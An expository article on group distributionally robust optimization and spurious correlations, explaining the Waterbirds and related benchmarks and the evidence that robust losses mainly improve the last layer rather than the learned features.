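# Why group distributionally robust optimization barely improves the learned representation

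## Spurious features, group DRO and the last-layer refit

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) divides a classifier's training data into groups and tries to make the classifier good on whichever group it currently handles worst, whereas ordinary training makes it good on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave the method its present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which applied it to large neural networks. Researchers use it mostly against spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most of the training data but do not determine the label. For example, a network might classify birds by the scenery behind them, which works for most photographs but fails for a duck in a wood.

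Group DRO often raises accuracy on the ducks in woods by a wide margin. It may do so by changing what the network extracts from a picture, so that the network has better information about the bird. Or ordinary training may extract that information too, and group DRO may only make the network's final step give more weight to the bird and less to the scenery. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, concluded that the gain comes largely from better weighting, because ordinary features did about as well as group DRO's once both had a new final step fitted to balanced data. This matters in practice because refitting the final step is a small statistical problem, while group DRO has to train the whole network.

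### Waterbirds

Most of the argument relies on one small dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest), and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which doesn't determine the label but is correlated with it in the training data, where 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

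A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, which gives Waterbirds four.

| Group | Training images | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% | majority |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% | minority |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | minority |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% | majority |

Majority groups follow the correlation and minority groups break it. (Anyone who looks up these counts may find them against the wrong birds. Both Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the 3,498 to waterbirds on water. The dataset's makers put the 56 with waterbirds on land, and the table follows them.)

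A classifier that ignores the bird and uses only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, but would get all 240 minority images wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure almost completely, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all groups, on which this classifier scores zero. To measure it with reasonable precision, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. A network they trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Waterbirds is still a standard test, and *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) uses it with group DRO among the baselines.

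### Where a prediction can go wrong

A typical classifier has two parts. A feature extractor, which is nearly all of the network, turns the input x into a list of numbers e(x), called the features or the representation. The last layer is a linear classifier. For each label, it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then it predicts the label with the highest score. ResNet-50, the image network used in most Waterbirds experiments, has 2,048 features.

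An invented example shows why the distinction between the representation and the last layer matters. Suppose the representation consists of a feature b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and a feature s, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The last layer computes b + 2s and answers "waterbird" when the total is positive. A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the answer is wrong even though b identifies the bird perfectly. Changing the last layer to b + 0.5s raises the total to 0.5, which corrects the answer without changing the representation.

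In this example the core feature is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can recover it from the representation. A network whose features contained no information about b would make the same mistake on the same picture, so worst-group accuracy alone can't be used to distinguish the two networks. But no choice of last-layer weights could correct the mistake in the second network.

### Training for the average and training for the worst group

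Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the training examples, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss within group g, n_g for the number of examples in the group and n for the total. Then ERM solves

min over θ of Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g(θ).

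The average training loss weights each group in proportion to its size. On Waterbirds, landbirds on land get 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land about 1%, so a network can do very badly on waterbirds on land with little increase in its average loss.

Group DRO replaces the average by a maximum:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

Only the group with the highest loss matters now, whatever its size. An equivalent form turns out to be more useful for computation. Give each group a weight q_g, with the weights non-negative and adding up to 1, and let an adversary choose them:

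min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ).

The two forms agree because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the worst group. The second form also explains the name, since each choice of q describes a possible test population with its own mix of groups, and the network must perform well on all of them. Sagawa and colleagues preferred this to more general kinds of robustness, which guard against any distribution near the training data and so may train the network for implausible ones.

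Group DRO requires someone to label every training example with its group, although the finished network does not need the labels to make predictions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods on scarce and heavily skewed image data. They found that this dependence on group labels hinders many methods in practice, because labeling by hand is often infeasible.

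### The algorithm

The obvious procedure would be to find the worst group, train on it alone for a step, and repeat. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, sketches the method in roughly this way before giving the real version. Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually, which they found important for stability. Their original algorithm handles one example at a time; *CTC-DRO* (2025), which adapts group DRO to speech recognition, sets out the form for small batches of data. With normalization included, one step goes as follows:

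1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group in the batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the network's parameters to reduce Σ_g q_g · L_g.

With two groups weighted 0.5 each, losses of 0.1 and 2.0, and a step size of 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0.05) ≈ 1.05 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.72. The weights become about 0.53 and 1.36, which normalize to about 0.28 and 0.72. The next gradient step therefore weights the higher-loss group more than two and a half times as heavily as the other.

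If the losses stayed the same, a second round would bring the weights to about 0.13 and 0.87, and the second group would eventually take nearly all the weight. Normally its loss falls as the network fits it, and the weights settle or swing back, but this doesn't always happen. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), an application to chest scans, uses a much smaller step size of 0.01 and adds a penalty that pulls the weights back toward equality, to keep a single hard group from taking all the weight.

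Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the case for using the algorithm on them is empirical. It adds less than 5% to the training time of a run with the same number of steps.

### The need for regularization

Sagawa and colleagues, who invented group DRO, used standard settings to train networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ERM and group DRO then had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM, but that was still far below its average accuracy.

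The larger gains came with strong regularization, which stops the network from fitting every training example. Once the network fits them all, no group has much loss left for the group weights to act on. On Waterbirds, the team raised the coefficient of the ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0, and group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy. With early stopping after a single pass through the data, it reached 86.0%. ERM got worse in both cases, falling to 21.3% with the stronger penalty and 6.7% with early stopping, so regularization alone did not produce the gains.

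Because small groups are easier to overfit, a further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where C is a constant to tune. C = 2 did best on the Waterbirds validation data. It adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Together, this adjustment and the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

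### Simpler ways to rebalance

Group DRO is a robust loss, meaning any objective that gives some groups or examples more weight than their share of the data. Idrissi and colleagues compared it with four simpler schemes that set the balance before training starts.

- **Reweighting by group** samples training examples so that every group appears equally often in expectation. On Waterbirds a given waterbird on land then comes up about 62 times as often as a given landbird on land.
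- **Reweighting by class** does the same for the labels and needs no group annotations.
- **Subsampling to equal groups** discards data until every group is as small as the smallest. Waterbirds shrinks from 4,795 images to 224.
- **Subsampling to equal classes** discards data until every label has the same number of examples.

The two class-based schemes don't change the correlation, so after class balancing, 95% of the waterbirds are still on water and 95% of the landbirds are still on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) offers another method for when the training data has no group labels. It trains a first network briefly, uses the examples that network misclassifies as a stand-in for the minority groups, and gives them extra weight in a second run.

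In theory, fixed weights cannot always replace group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses some fixed weighting always leads to the group DRO solution, although finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. They constructed a case with two data points and one parameter in which group DRO keeps the worse of the two losses at 0.6, while every fixed weighting leaves it at 1.0.

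It is less clear how much this matters on real data. In Sagawa and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, group-balanced sampling reached 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and repeated each setting five times. They got 87.6% for reweighting by group, 89.1% for subsampling to equal groups and 87.1% for group DRO, but the results varied enough between runs that the order means little. Group DRO had a clear lead on only one of their four datasets, a language task called MultiNLI.

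### Refitting the last layer

None of these comparisons shows which part of the network improved. Finding out requires freezing the features and retraining only the last layer, which is called a last-layer refit. Kirichenko and colleagues call their version, which uses group-balanced data, deep feature reweighting (DFR). They proposed it as a practical remedy for networks trained with ERM, but it works the same way on networks trained by any other method.

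1. **Freeze the features.** Throw away the trained last layer and leave the rest of the network as it is. Run the held-out images through it and store the feature vectors. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. **Draw a balanced subset.** Keep every example of the smallest held-out group and a random selection of equal size from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set has 467, 466, 133 and 133 images in its four groups, so a balanced subset has 4 × 133 = 532. Background and label are unrelated within it.
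3. **Fit a regularized logistic regression.** This is a linear classifier from the features to the label, and it becomes the new last layer. Its ℓ1 penalty charges for the absolute size of each weight and sets many weights to exactly zero.
4. **Repeat and average.** Do this ten times with different random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fit on half of the validation data, pick the strength that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on all the validation data.

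With 2,048 features and about 500 examples, a linear classifier can easily overfit, and leaving out the ℓ1 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging mattered more on CelebA, where one fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%. The data should also be new to the network. On CelebA, a balanced subset of the training images gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for held-out images.

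Izmailov and colleagues compared training methods by measuring each network's worst-group accuracy twice, first as trained (base accuracy) and then after refitting the last layer on balanced data with the features unchanged (refit accuracy). If group DRO gives a better representation of the core feature than ERM, it should keep an advantage after both networks have had the same refit. If group DRO is ahead in base accuracy but not in refit accuracy, this suggests that the advantage came from the last layer.

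### The other benchmarks

Izmailov and colleagues ran this comparison on Waterbirds and five further datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond | Gender: 94% of the blond examples are women |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither | Negation words such as "never" in the second sentence, which go with contradiction |
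| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a gender, religious or other identity group |
| FMOW | Sort satellite images into 62 types of building or land use | Region of the world |
| CXR-14 | Detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray | A chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition |

The strength of the correlation varies a good deal between datasets. In MultiNLI, 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The correlation is much weaker in CivilComments, where 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

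FMOW and CXR-14 also pose a different kind of problem from Waterbirds. FMOW's groups are regions, regardless of label, and the difficulty is that some regions have few images. About 2% of the training images come from Africa and 45% from Europe. The validation and test images are also from later years than the training images, so refitting the last layer on validation data can adapt it to the later period as well as to the balance of regions.

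CXR-14 has no known examples of healthy patients with a drain. Within this dataset, a network is therefore never wrong to treat a drain as a sign of illness, but it can miss sick patients who have not yet had one. Balancing all the combinations of label and drain is impossible, so Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer on all the validation data without balancing. Because collapsed lungs are rare, they also replaced accuracy with the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably the classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. They reported the lower of its values for patients with and without a drain.

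## The view that robust losses mainly reweight the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues, two teams with three members in common, argue that when a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the fault usually lies in the weights of the last layer, and that group DRO helps mainly by correcting them. Researchers had previously blamed the representation. They assumed that a network that judges birds by their backgrounds had learned about backgrounds instead of birds, so the whole network had to be retrained with a better objective.

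In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) independently reached much the same conclusion about a different problem, classifying a kind of data that is absent from the training set.

### The logic of the comparison

Measuring every network before and after the same refit shows how much of group DRO's lead comes from the last layer and how much from the features.

Write B for base accuracy and R for refit accuracy. Group DRO's lead over ERM then splits up as follows:

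B_DRO − B_ERM = (R_ERM − B_ERM) + (R_DRO − R_ERM) − (R_DRO − B_DRO).

This holds for any four numbers because the R terms cancel, so what matters is the relative size of the parts. R_ERM − B_ERM is the accuracy that ERM loses through poor last-layer weights. R_DRO − R_ERM is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of features. R_DRO − B_DRO is the accuracy that group DRO could still gain from a better last layer. If group DRO worked by improving the representation, most of its lead would come from R_DRO − R_ERM.

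The reasoning relies on the refit doing about equally well on both sets of features. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the refit may not find the best linear classifier, and refit accuracy has other weaknesses as a measure.

### Results on six datasets

Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with ERM, reweighting by class, reweighting by group, and group DRO. Every network had already been pretrained on a large general dataset. For Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. For CXR-14, they used another image network, DenseNet-121, also pretrained on ImageNet. For the two text datasets, they used BERT, a language network pretrained on books and English Wikipedia.

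The team carefully tuned only group DRO. On Waterbirds, they tried three pairs of learning rate and weight decay (the ℓ2 penalty on large parameters), each with six values of the adjustment C, and then a further range of weight decays. They kept the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM and the reweighting schemes ran on default settings that nobody had tuned for worst-group accuracy. This favors group DRO in base accuracy, but less clearly in refit accuracy, because the team would have passed over a group DRO run with excellent features and a mediocre last layer.

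On Waterbirds, ERM had a base accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. After the refit, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Putting these into the equation gives

21.8 = 22.3 − 1.1 + 0.6.

Group DRO's accuracy was 21.8 points higher than ERM's. Refitting the last layer raised ERM's accuracy by 22.3 points, slightly more than the original gap, and lowered group DRO's by 0.6 points. After both were refit, group DRO was 1.1 points behind, so its features were if anything slightly worse, though the difference is too small to make much of.

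The next table gives the figures for all five datasets on which the team could run group DRO. They are worst-group accuracies in percent, with one standard deviation over three runs where the paper gives it. (They come from the paper's appendix, which differs from its main text by 0.1 on Waterbirds.)

| Dataset | ERM, base | ERM, refit | Group DRO, base | Group DRO, refit | Group DRO's lead, base | Group DRO's lead, refit |
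|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 ± 2.0 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 21.8 | −1.2 |
| CelebA | 44.0 ± 2.1 | 89.4 ± 0.9 | 90.6 ± 1.6 | 91.1 ± 0.1 | 46.6 | 1.7 |
| FMOW | 31.4 ± 0.7 | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 72.6 ± 0.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 19.4 | −1.5 |

The pattern is most dramatic on CelebA, where ERM gets fewer than half of its worst group right, group DRO gets nine in ten, and a refit of ERM closes nearly all of the gap. Group DRO also keeps its largest advantage after the refit on CelebA, at 1.7 points. With three runs of each method, it is hard to say whether this is a real improvement in the features, but it may well be, since Izmailov and colleagues remark that group DRO typically stays slightly ahead after the refit. FMOW offers little evidence either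 way, because group DRO barely helped there even before the refit.

On CivilComments, the refit lowered group DRO's accuracy from 80.4% to 77.3%. The new last layer was therefore worse than the one it replaced, and 77.3% understates what a linear classifier can do with those features. A rough correction is to use the better of each network's two accuracies. This puts group DRO 1.6 points ahead of ERM on CivilComments instead of 1.5 behind, but its lead still doesn't exceed 1.7 points on any of the five datasets.

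Reweighting gave similar results. On FMOW, both schemes were within a point of ERM before and after the refit. On MultiNLI, reweighting by group lowered base accuracy to 62.0%, from 67.5% with ERM, and the refit removed most of that difference too (71.6% for reweighting against 72.6% for ERM). CXR-14 has no group labels on its training data, so the team could compare only ERM with reweighting by class. Reweighting raised the area under the ROC curve for the worse-served patients from 68.8% to 71.3% before the refit. After it, the area was 71.6% for ERM and 72.5% for reweighting.

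After the refit, no robust loss beat ERM by more than 1.7 points on any of these datasets. The authors concluded that such methods succeed "because they improve the last linear layer, not the underlying feature representations."

They also refitted the last layer of a range of group DRO runs on each dataset, including runs with poor settings. This often helped the weaker runs a lot but did not improve the best ones, which suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer for its features. FMOW was the exception, because the refit there also adapts the last layer to a later period. That would explain why ERM and group DRO both gained about ten points.

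This finding fits the last-layer view but can't establish it alone, because a network with better features and a good last layer wouldn't gain from a refit either. The argument also depends on the other half of the comparison, in which refitted ERM reaches about the same level.

### Early stopping and weight decay

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs regularization to do well. If the last-layer view is right, regularization should mostly affect base accuracy and leave refit accuracy unchanged.

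Izmailov and colleagues tested this for early stopping, in which they kept the version of the network that did best on its worst validation group instead of the final version. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the end of training, then the accuracy with early stopping.

| Dataset | Method | Base accuracy | Refit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Reweighting by class | 65.4 → 74.5 | 90.4 → 89.1 |
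| Waterbirds | Reweighting by group | 67.7 → 77.4 | 91.3 → 90.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 68.5 → 90.7 | 88.2 → 89.9 |
| CelebA | Reweighting by class | 46.1 → 76.8 | 88.3 → 89.6 |
| CelebA | Reweighting by group | 49.1 → 83.7 | 85.4 → 89.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 66.3 → 90.6 | 90.4 → 91.1 |
| CivilComments | Reweighting by class | 63.4 → 78.9 | 78.5 → 76.9 |
| CivilComments | Reweighting by group | 73.5 → 74.7 | 79.3 → 77.0 |
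| CivilComments | Group DRO | 70.6 → 80.4 | 80.2 → 77.3 |

Stopping early often raises base accuracy by 10 points or more, and on CelebA always by more than 20. It usually changes refit accuracy by less than three points, and lowers it more often than it raises it. The one clear exception is reweighting by group on CelebA, where stopping early raised accuracy by 4.4 points even after the refit, so longer training does seem to have damaged the features in that case.

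Without early stopping, group DRO's base accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.5% at the end of training, about the same as ERM's, yet a refit of that same network gave 88.2%. The authors suggest that networks may shift weight onto the spurious feature late in training while the information about the core feature stays in the representation. Similarly, ERM's refit accuracy was close to its best within five passes through the data on every dataset, and longer training didn't reduce it, even where base accuracy fell.

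Varying weight decay on CelebA gives an even sharper contrast between base and refit accuracy. ERM with no weight decay had the worst base accuracy of all the settings tried, about five points below the best, but the best refit accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found on Waterbirds that raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced base accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%, but refit accuracy only from 92.9% to 88.0%.

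However, the features learned on FMOW benefited from some weight decay, and very strong weight decay can ruin a representation. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues got a refit accuracy of 73.8% without weight decay, 74.6% with a coefficient of 1, and only 39.9% with a coefficient of 10. Within the usual range, though, weight decay seems to affect mostly the last layer.

### Birds without backgrounds

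All of this evidence depends on the refit, but Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a test without one. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on Waterbirds, left the whole network unchanged, and replaced the background of every test image with plain gray.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
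| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on the standard 95% data classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly on normal pictures. It got 93.7% on the same birds against a gray background, less than two points below a network trained only on birds against gray. So training with a strong spurious correlation had barely reduced the network's ability to recognize a bird. Accuracy on gray was 94% even when the training data contained no minority images.

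The team looked at the scores inside the network to see why. The score for a complete picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is the b + 2s classifier from the earlier example, in which a large background term outweighs the bird term, but the bird term determines the prediction when the background is removed.

The same effect appears when the bird is the misleading cue instead of the background. When the team trained networks to classify the background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on full images and 93.1% on images with the birds removed.

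Removing a feature is an imperfect test because a blank area isn't necessarily neutral. The same authors point out, about a different set of images, that a network may treat an empty region as evidence for one of the labels. These networks also started from ImageNet pretraining, which on Waterbirds accounts for much of their ability to recognize birds. Still, the result agrees with the refit experiments, which depend on quite different assumptions.

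### Refitted ERM against group DRO

Kirichenko and colleagues compared an ERM model given a new last layer with an unmodified group DRO model on four benchmarks. This is the relevant comparison for someone who just wants an accurate classifier.

| Dataset | ERM, base | ERM, refit on held-out data | ERM, refit on training data | Group DRO, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 91.4 |
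| CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 0.3 | 74.7 ± 0.7 | 71.5 ± 0.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 ± 0.6 | 70.1 ± 0.8 | 58.0 ± 1.3 | 69.9 |

(The CivilComments figures are lower than those of Izmailov and colleagues because this team scored 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of label and type of identity, where the later paper used four.)

With held-out data, the refit roughly matches group DRO on three of the four datasets. Both methods also reduce average accuracy by similar amounts. On Waterbirds, average accuracy is 98.1% for ERM, 94.2% for refitted ERM and 93.5% for group DRO.

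The two methods use different information, however. The refit needs group labels only for the validation set, but it trains on that set, whereas group DRO uses it only for tuning. A refit on a balanced part of the training data does much worse on both CivilComments and CelebA. The paper attributes this to the network having already trained on those minority examples, so their features no longer resemble those of new minority examples.

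Their remedy was to leave minority groups out when training the features and use them only to train the last layer. This version uses the same data and labels as group DRO. It reached 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments. That is about as good as group DRO on the image datasets and three to five points worse on the text datasets.

Retraining more of the network on balanced data did not help on Waterbirds. Retraining the last two layers gave the same 93.1% as retraining only the last one, retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining everything from scratch gave 35.6%. One might expect more retraining to help if the features were the real problem, but these results are weak evidence about the features because a few hundred balanced pictures are far too few to train a deep network.

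MultiNLI fits this view least well. Group DRO leads by 3.0 points there even when the refit has held-out data. Idrissi and colleagues also found group DRO clearly ahead on MultiNLI, but on no other dataset in their comparison, so the lead is probably not due to chance. The method Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains the whole network but uses the same group labels as the refit, also did better on this dataset, with 76.6%.

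Group DRO may learn better features for comparing sentences, or its last layer may be better because it was trained on more data. Group DRO trains on about 206,000 sentence pairs, while each balanced subset used for the refit contains fewer than 4,000. Izmailov and colleagues' experiment supports the second explanation, because their group DRO network was only 0.7 points ahead of ERM after the refit. But their network was also weaker to begin with, at 73.5% instead of 77.7%. Refitting the network that reached 77.7% would test this directly, but neither team reports having done it. It is therefore quite possible that group DRO improves the features somewhat on MultiNLI.

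### Data from a new domain

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied domain generalization, where a model is trained on data from several sources, called domains, and tested on data from another. A typical task is to train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of objects and then recognize the same kinds of objects in sketches. Networks usually do much worse on the new domain, and Rosenfeld and colleagues wanted to know whether the features or the last layer caused the drop.

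They compared three ways of training a ResNet-50:

- **Ordinary training** fits the whole network to the training domains with ERM.
- **Full access** fits the whole network to all the domains, including examples from the test domain. This removes the difficulty and shows roughly how well a network could do.
- **Last-layer access** takes the features from ordinary training, freezes them, and uses examples from all the domains only to fit a new last layer.

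The paper calls using test-domain data "cheating", since nobody would have it in practice, but accuracy was always measured on separate examples. Giving only the last layer access to this data beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 points. It shouldn't have helped much if ordinary training had failed to learn features that carry over. The results were usually close to those from giving the whole network access, and occasionally better, although they were about five points worse on a few domains.

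The useful features must have come largely from ERM on the training domains. A linear classifier with 2,048 features might be able to separate almost anything, but the same kind of last layer did not reliably give good accuracy when fitted to the pretrained network before it had trained on any of the domains.

In a further experiment they froze the ERM features and trained only the last layer with several different objectives, this time without test-domain data. Group DRO, with the domains as its groups, had a higher average accuracy than ERM on 12 of the 18 test domains. The margins were mostly small, and ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 points on the four domains of the Office-Home dataset. When other researchers had earlier trained whole networks with group DRO, it did worse than ERM, by 5 to 10 points on some domains of the DomainNet dataset. Group DRO therefore seems to be a good way to train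 a linear classifier even where it is a poor way to train a deep network.

The same was true of invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that looks for features on which a single classifier is the best choice in every domain. IRM often beat ERM on frozen features, but simply reweighting the domains did too, by about as much. IRM's accuracy also tended to fall as the penalty that is supposed to produce invariance was strengthened. The authors concluded that IRM's benefit came mainly from reweighting.

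Their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression, follows from this view. It keeps the ERM features, rescales them within each domain so that all domains have the same spread, and then fits one linear classifier. On Office-Home, it beat group DRO on the same features by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

These experiments support the claim that ERM's features are good and that robust objectives can help through the last layer alone. They can't rule out that group DRO would have learned even better features, because they don't compare ERM's features with those of a network trained by group DRO. Only the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues addresses that possibility. Rosenfeld and colleagues also caution that features can be sufficient for a task without corresponding to anything meaningful, and they still see a place for methods that train the whole network.

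### Earlier work on rare classes and subgroups

The same idea had already appeared in research on long-tailed recognition, which means classifying images when a few classes have many examples and most have very few. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked whether the standard remedies for this imbalance improved the representation or only moved the boundaries between classes. One of their datasets had 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each.

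When they trained whole networks, sampling the rare classes more often did raise accuracy. But when they trained the features first and the last layer separately, the best features came from ordinary sampling, with no balancing at all. Only the last layer needed correcting, and it didn't even need retraining. Ordinary training tends to give a common class a longer vector of last-layer weights than a rare one, which pushes its scores up. The authors divided each class's weight vector w by its own length raised to a power τ between 0 and 1:

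w′ = w / ‖w‖^τ.

With τ = 0.5, a vector four times as long as another ends up only twice as long. This adjustment alone, which has one number to tune, was enough for strong results.

Their methods don't transfer directly to spurious correlations, where the groups need balancing instead of the classes.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, came closer to the problem of group DRO by studying very large networks that fit their training data perfectly and do well on average but badly on rare subgroups. They showed that in certain settings one can correct this after training by retraining the last layer on the learned features, or just by moving the classifier's threshold between the two labels. They retrained on the same training data, which later turned out to work less well than using held-out data.

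### How far the claim extends

In their direct comparison of objectives, Izmailov and colleagues tested group DRO, reweighting by class, and reweighting by group. All three change only how much each example counts in training. The team did not test, for example, methods that push a network to learn several different kinds of features, and they left open whether another method could produce much better features than ERM.

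Training on new data can do more than reweight the last layer. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly go by an object's texture when its texture and shape disagree. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted only the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raises it to 81.4%, so the last layer was not the only obstacle to using shape.

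The range of networks tested with group DRO is also narrow. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds to compare architectures and kinds of pretraining, all with ERM. For group DRO they used one design per dataset, either ResNet-50 or BERT. Both designs date from before 2019 and both were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without pretraining. Results from refitting may also depend on the details in newer networks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that with Swin-Tiny, a more recent image network, worst-group accuracy depended heavily on how the data were balanced.

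Finally, the benchmarks all had thousands of training examples and enough held-out data for a refit. Delzer and Bender used training sets of only about 800 to 1,200 images, and group DRO did better than the refit. They think this is probably because group DRO can update every parameter of the network and learns from the whole training set, whereas the refit used only a small part of it. These two explanations have different implications for the features, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

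## The view that the training objective can still improve the features

Izmailov and colleagues left open whether some other objective could produce much better features than ERM, and several research groups think one can. These groups mostly accept that ERM learns something about the core feature. But they believe that feature quality often limits how robust a classifier can be, and that a well-chosen objective can raise this limit even if plain group DRO does not.

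This view combines the claim that ERM's features can be improved with the claim that robust losses improve them. The first could be true without the second, since better features might come from a different kind of training. Testing either claim requires giving ERM's features the same balanced refit as the new ones, and most of the work supporting this view lacks that comparison.

### Two features learned at different speeds

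In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to reconcile the last-layer view with the older idea that ERM learns the wrong features. They argue that ERM learns both the core and the spurious feature, but learns the more strongly correlated one faster.

They proved this for an artificial kind of data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and an input made of two patches. One patch is noise, and the other is

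x₁ = y · r · v₁ + y · s · v₂.

Here v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular directions that represent the core and the spurious feature. The number r is −1 with probability α and +1 otherwise, so the core feature points to the right label with probability 1 − α. The number s is defined the same way for the spurious feature, with β in place of α. The data come from several domains that share the same α but differ in β, so only the core feature is equally reliable in all of them. In the main example, α is 0.25, and β is 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. The core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, and the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second.

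The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Suppose both features do better than chance and the spurious one is more reliable on average. Chen and colleagues proved that ERM then strengthens both features, but strengthens the spurious one more at every step.

At each step, the core feature's coefficient grows in proportion to the average of r over the training examples, with less weight on examples that the network already classifies confidently. All examples have about equal weight at the start, so the growth is proportional to 1 − 2α = 0.5. The corresponding figure for the spurious feature averages 0.7 over the two domains. The core and spurious features therefore both grow from the first step, in a ratio of about 5 to 7.

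With plenty of data, training would end at the weights that minimize the average loss, which are log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 for the core feature and log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7 for the spurious feature. The network would then follow the spurious feature whenever the two disagree, as the b + 2s classifier does, even though it has also learned the core feature. Chen and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of why refitting the last layer works so well.

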